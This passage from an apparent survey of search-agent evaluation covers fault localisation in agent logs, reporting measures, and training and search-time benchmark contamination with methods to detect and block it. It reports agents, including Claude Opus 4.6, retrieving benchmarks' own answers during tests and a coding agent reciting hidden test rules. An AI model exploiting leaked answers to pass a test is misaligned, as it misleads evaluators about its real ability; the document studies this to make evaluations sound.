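In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered more than 80% of three-hop MuSiQue questions correctly whichever step was spoiled, usually because a later search made up for the damage. A bad search in a log is therefore weak evidence about why a run failed.

A language model read the log of each failed run and tried to identify the faulty step. It was right 26% of the time for faults at the first step, 25% at the second and 43% at the third. Random guessing among the three steps would be right a third of the time. The model also had the correct answer to the question, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have.

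One question asks for the president of the country that set up a Commission of Truth and Friendship with Indonesia, which the agent had to identify as East Timor. The researchers replaced "East Timor" in the agent's documents with "Chris Harrison", and the agent eventually reported that it could not find the president's name. The language model attributed the failure to the third step, where the agent had looked for the president, but the error was in the second step.

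A method that takes more computation repairs one step at a time and checks whether the answer becomes right. It found 51% of the faults that occurred at the first step, 25% of those at the second and 48% of those at the third. Repairing the faulty step may not correct the answer, because the log still contains later searches that the agent based on the fault.

### What to report besides accuracy

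A tester can rarely prove what caused each error, but a few more measures narrow the possibilities. Evidence recall is the most useful where a benchmark has labelled documents. Low recall means the agent did not find the evidence, while high recall with low accuracy means it found the evidence but misused it. Recall is usually underestimated, because nobody can label every useful page in a large corpus. In BrowseComp-Plus, o3 also proposed the initial pages, so the labels may favour documents that OpenAI's models find easily.

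Citation quality shows whether a reader can check the answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, Opus 4 found about 51% of the evidence and gpt-oss-120B found about 53%. Gpt-oss-120B answered correctly more often (42.9% versus 36.1%), but it cited only 56% of the evidence it had found, compared with 72% for Opus 4.

It also helps to know whether a system recognises that it has failed. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. With the stronger retriever, this gap was 9 points for GPT-5 and 55 for GPT-4.1, which was often confident in wrong answers. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) gives an agent credit for refusing to answer when it has not found enough evidence. It weights that credit by how often the agent does find enough, so an agent can't score well by searching a little and refusing nearly everything.

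A report should also give the number of searches and the cost. Poudel and colleagues recommend comparing systems with the same search and token budgets, or showing accuracy at several levels of cost. They also recommend reporting the date of any web access, the number of documents per search, and the version of the model judge.

Finally, a report should give the number of runs and how much the results varied. Poudel and colleagues found that most studies leave this out, and therefore did not test whether the differences between systems were statistically significant. A score of 70% on 830 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Agents add variation because the same agent can choose different searches on a second attempt.

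Some agents in the planted-fault experiment might also have failed on a second run without a fault. Pothuru and colleagues say the experiment needs a control in which the agent resumes from an unspoiled step, but they have not yet run it, so they can't tell how many of the failures the planted faults caused.

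## How much of a score comes from answers already known or leaked?

Oracle runs and planted faults help explain wrong answers, but right answers need explaining too, because a system may have known the answer before the test began or found a page that reproduces the test.

### Remembered facts and leaked answers

Training contamination means a benchmark's own questions or answers were in the model's training data. Search-time contamination means a system finds them on the web while it takes the test. Ordinary knowledge is different from both. On the Opera House question, for example, a model that remembers both the architect and the year he died doesn't need to search, but it still has to connect the two facts. Remembering the facts removes the test of retrieval but leaves some of the test of reasoning. If the model learned the question together with its answer, or finds a page that contains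 both, the question no longer tests retrieval or reasoning.

| Family | If the model remembers the facts | If the model finds the test's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop: TriviaQA | It answers without searching | It copies the answer, much as it would from any page with the fact |
| Multi-hop: HotpotQA | It skips a search but may still have to connect the facts | It skips the searches and the connection |
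| Web browsing: BrowseComp | It starts with a likely candidate and only checks it | It has no candidates to eliminate |
| Multiple choice: MMLU-Pro | It still has to apply what it knows, but search has less to add | It picks the right option without solving the problem |
| Mathematics: MATH | It still has to choose and apply the theorem | It copies the final answer without a derivation |
| Code: LiveCodeBench | It still has to turn a known technique into a program | It copies a working program |

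For the last three families, remembering facts is no fault, since their authors did not set out to test retrieval.

### What models know keeps growing

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, gave three Qwen models the same questions about films and sports but no documents. The questions date from March 2024. The table shows the percentage each model got right and the date its training data ends.

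| Questions | Qwen2-72B (June 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (October 2023) | Qwen3-32B (mid-2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, all | 24.4 | 34.3 | 43.9 |
| Films, fast-changing facts | 5.4 | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| Sports, all | 16.2 | 23.8 | 32.7 |
| Sports, fast-changing facts | 3.8 | 11.6 | 27.4 |

When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021), and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). A retrieval system that switches to a newer model can therefore score higher on an old benchmark even if its retrieval hasn't improved.

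Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain the rise, because Qwen3-32B's rating on a chatbot leaderboard was only 6.7% above Qwen2-72B's. That comparison is weak, because only the point difference between two such ratings is meaningful. The 84-point difference means that people would prefer the newer model about 62% of the time. The rows on fast-changing facts are better evidence, because a model can't use reasoning alone to find a result from after its training data ends.

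The same growth affects BrowseComp. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of its questions in a single reply with no search. Open models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. GPT-5.5 scores about 84% with search, so it may already have known up to a third of the answers it got right.

However, models don't always give the answers they know. In *LiveBrowseComp*, six models searched the BrowseComp-Plus corpus after the testers had removed every document that supports an answer. With four attempts per question, the models averaged 26.1% closed-book but only 6.2% when searching this corpus. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models seem to have dropped correct answers when their searches didn't confirm them.

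### Test questions in the training data

The results above could all occur without a leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked test questions directly. It tests four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants and continue whatever text they receive. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one test question. The models kept writing after they had answered, and sometimes they wrote out other questions from the same test, in the original order and with the answers. One copied a programming exercise, including its misspelling of "example".

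A test question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer, and the prompt had not contained that text. The table gives the percentage of questions in each test that counted as leaked.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
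| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MATH500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

A match is strong evidence of a leak, since a model is very unlikely to invent the same question word for word. Finding no matches is weaker evidence that a benchmark is clean, because a model may have learned a question without being able to recite it. Contamination also differs between models, so a benchmark can't be called clean or contaminated in general. GPQA looks clean for three of these models but badly compromised for the fourth, ERNIE-5.5-Flash. If ERNIE-5.5-Flash were tested on GPQA with and without search, its closed-book score would probably be too high and the measured gain from search too small.

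*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculates the scores on 20 tests with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moves it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3-preview each lose about 1.5 points or less. This method overcorrects for a heavily contaminated model, which could have solved some of the leaked questions without the leak. For example, ERNIE-5.5-Flash's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, falls from 100% to 3.7%, and 3.7% is a poor estimate of how well it programs.

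Tests of coding agents also show signs of leaks. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, asks for a four-part harmony but gives no vocal ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It mentioned such hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3.

### Finding the answers during the test

Ziwen Han and colleagues gave the first formal account of search-time contamination in 2025. They detected it by checking whether an agent's search results led to a site that hosts datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, credit them but point out that this check misses leaks on other sites, and that a dataset's page may not show the answers. They separate three grades of leakage:

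1. A search result links to a page that seems to belong to a benchmark or a question bank. A program detects this by matching web addresses against a list of patterns.
2. A page the agent opens contains the test question, or its source text, without the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's.
3. A page contains both the question and its answer. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decides this.

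On 160 questions that people also labelled, the judge found 83% of the exposed answers and had no false positives. On another set, people agreed with about 95% of its findings.

Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six sets of medical and scientific questions, with and without web access. In the table, a "flagged" question has a leak of any grade, and the last three columns give the percentage of correct answers.

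| Question set | Questions | Flagged | Answer exposed | Without web | With web | With web, unflagged questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.4 | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, checked subset | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4 | 24.8 | 20.8 |
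| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

The paper reports that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the four-percentage-point gap between 24.8% and 20.8% on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. The evidence for it is weak. The agent got 16 of the 77 unflagged questions right and 21 of the 72 flagged ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The judge found an exposed answer for only three questions. The agent got all three right, but they can account for at most two of the four points.

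Exposed answers help an agent that finds them. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened a page containing the answer, and 79% of the time one step later. The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong. The weaker grades of leakage had no consistent effect.

A high rate of leakage can also make little difference to a score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, because its score had almost no room to rise.

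### Why leaked and unleaked questions are hard to compare

Comparing flagged with unflagged questions shows the effect of leaks only if the two groups are equally difficult, which Wang and colleagues state as an assumption. That assumption is doubtful, because an agent searches longer on hard questions and so has more chances to come across a leak.

Leaks can appear to lower an agent's score if they are more common on hard questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which an agent gets 90% right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. Suppose also that it encounters leaks on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and that the leaks have no effect on its answers. The leaked group then has 5 easy and 25 hard questions, and the agent gets 17 of the 30 right, or 57%. The other group has 45 easy and 25 hard questions, and the agent gets 53 of the 70 right, or 76%. The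 19-point gap comes entirely from the difference in difficulty. This may be why flagged questions had lower scores on MedQA and MedMCQA.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because well-known exam questions have more copies online and a model is more likely to have learned them in training.

### Running the same questions with leaks blocked

Testers avoid this problem by rerunning the same questions with the leaked pages blocked, as Pang and colleagues did for five open search agents. They counted a run as leaked if its searches or page requests matched a list of suspicious terms and a model judge confirmed that the returned text closely matched the test question. The figures are percentages and are consistent with one run on each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

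| Agent | Leaked runs | Correct on those questions, unfiltered | Correct on those questions, filtered | Correct overall, unfiltered | Correct overall, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |

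The overall score falls by roughly the share of leaked runs multiplied by the drop in accuracy on those runs. For Agents-A1 that is 0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5), or 5.1 points. Apodex-mini had a larger share of leaked runs than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its score fell less because it could solve most of the affected questions without the leaks.

The filter did not change the order of the five agents, but it moved Agents-A1 below Glasseeker-9B, Pang and colleagues' own agent, which scored 61.6% with the filter on. Losses of a few questions, such as Apodex-mini's two, could be due to chance.

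Anthropic's correction for Claude Opus 4.6 was much smaller. The model sometimes found the test's own answers instead of researching the questions. In March 2026, Anthropic ran an improved check on its multi-agent BrowseComp result and flagged 11 answers. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. For its best single-agent result, Anthropic did mark the three newly flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

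### Blocked sites and closed corpora

Blocking sites known to leak answers is the easiest remedy and keeps the live web as the test environment, but the list is never complete. Anthropic's improved check caught leaks that its first one had missed, and Wang and colleagues expect their URL patterns to miss some pages. A broad rule can also hide pages with legitimate evidence, and blocking doesn't stop a model from using answers it has already memorized.

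A closed corpus, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, keeps out every page that the tester didn't choose. But it makes the search less realistic, because few of the wrong pages look plausible. To add more plausible pages, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, built BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which uses more than 25 million Wikipedia documents. But it has only 232 questions, and the evidence for all of them must be in Wikipedia.

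The larger corpus is hard to search. In one system, a language model suggests words that the right document probably contains, then the system runs a single keyword search for them. The top 100 results included 36.1% of the documents it needed. The words come from the model's training, so memory still helps in a closed corpus, even though the prompt forbids the model to guess the answer itself.

### Questions about fresh events

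LiveBrowseComp tries to prevent models from answering from memory by requiring facts from the 90 days before its writers built it. They started from public databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software flaws, and left out widely reported events. Checkers then looked for older pages that could replace each recent one, and dropped a question if they could replace all of its recent pages.

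No model scored above 2% without search. With search, 11 models each averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Ten of them dropped by 23 to 36 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped by only 14 and moved from last place to sixth. People solved 31% of the questions they tried, compared with 30% on BrowseComp, so the drop probably isn't due to harder questions. Remembered facts seem to have raised BrowseComp scores a lot, and to have helped some models more than others.

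This method takes human labour that testers have to repeat. Three people tried each question, and the writers dropped it if any of the three solved it within 30 minutes. The facts also stop being fresh as soon as developers train new models on later data.

*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates question writing to make the benchmark easier to renew. One agent gathers recent facts from the web and writes a question, another discards doubtful or overexposed facts, and a third maps the reasoning to find shortcuts. The answer must depend on something from 2026, though some clues may be older. The benchmark has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese.

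Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, still scored 6.3% without tools, so a model can apparently guess some of the answers. The scores also depend on a limit of 40 tool calls. At its highest effort setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at a lower setting.

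Building the set automatically took about 40,000 GPU hours, or 50 per question, and the team plans only one update a year. Human reviewers checked 400 of the questions, and 87.8% passed every quality test. If the rest of the set is similar, nearly 100 of the 800 questions have some flaw.

Lin and colleagues' program collects papers posted after the tested models' training data ends and generates questions from them. It supplies the papers as a closed corpus, along with a graph of the facts they contain. A tester can regenerate the set for another field or period, but it covers only what recent research papers discuss.

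As with LiveCodeBench's date limits, freshness doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers online once testers have published them.

### Invented worlds

A model can't have memorized facts that were newly invented for a test. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) have a language model invent a future scenario about a pair of real names, such as two footballers or two car makers. Another model breaks the scenario into small facts that determine a single answer. A third acts as the search engine, returning four invented news items for each query.

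The simulated engine returns a fact only when the agent searches for one thing at a time. To find out which of two players scored more away goals in a future season, the agent has to look up each player separately. If it searches for who scored more, it gets vague commentary.

The benchmark has 1,608 questions, left after an automatic check removed 392 of the 2,000 drafts. Qwen3-32B answered 91.0% correctly when it was given the facts (an oracle run), but 18.4% when it had to search for them, making about two searches per question. GPT-5 scored 33.2% with search and found only 19% of the facts.

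These scores are low partly because the artificial search engine handles poorly some queries that a real one might answer. When Chen and colleagues explained how to phrase queries, Qwen3-32B's score rose to 27.2%. An invented world also can't test whether an agent recognises an unreliable website or copes with real pages that disagree, as SealQA does.

### Private test sets

Wang and colleagues also recommend restricting access to the questions, either by keeping test sets private or by requiring registration and banning redistribution. While the questions stay secret, this protects against both kinds of contamination and lets testers keep using the live web. However, testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, and each query an agent types into a search engine reveals part of a question.

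The larger drawback of a private test set is that outsiders can't check it and have to trust the people who keep it. Researchers found the ambiguous questions in BrowseComp, the duplicates in SimpleQA and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them.
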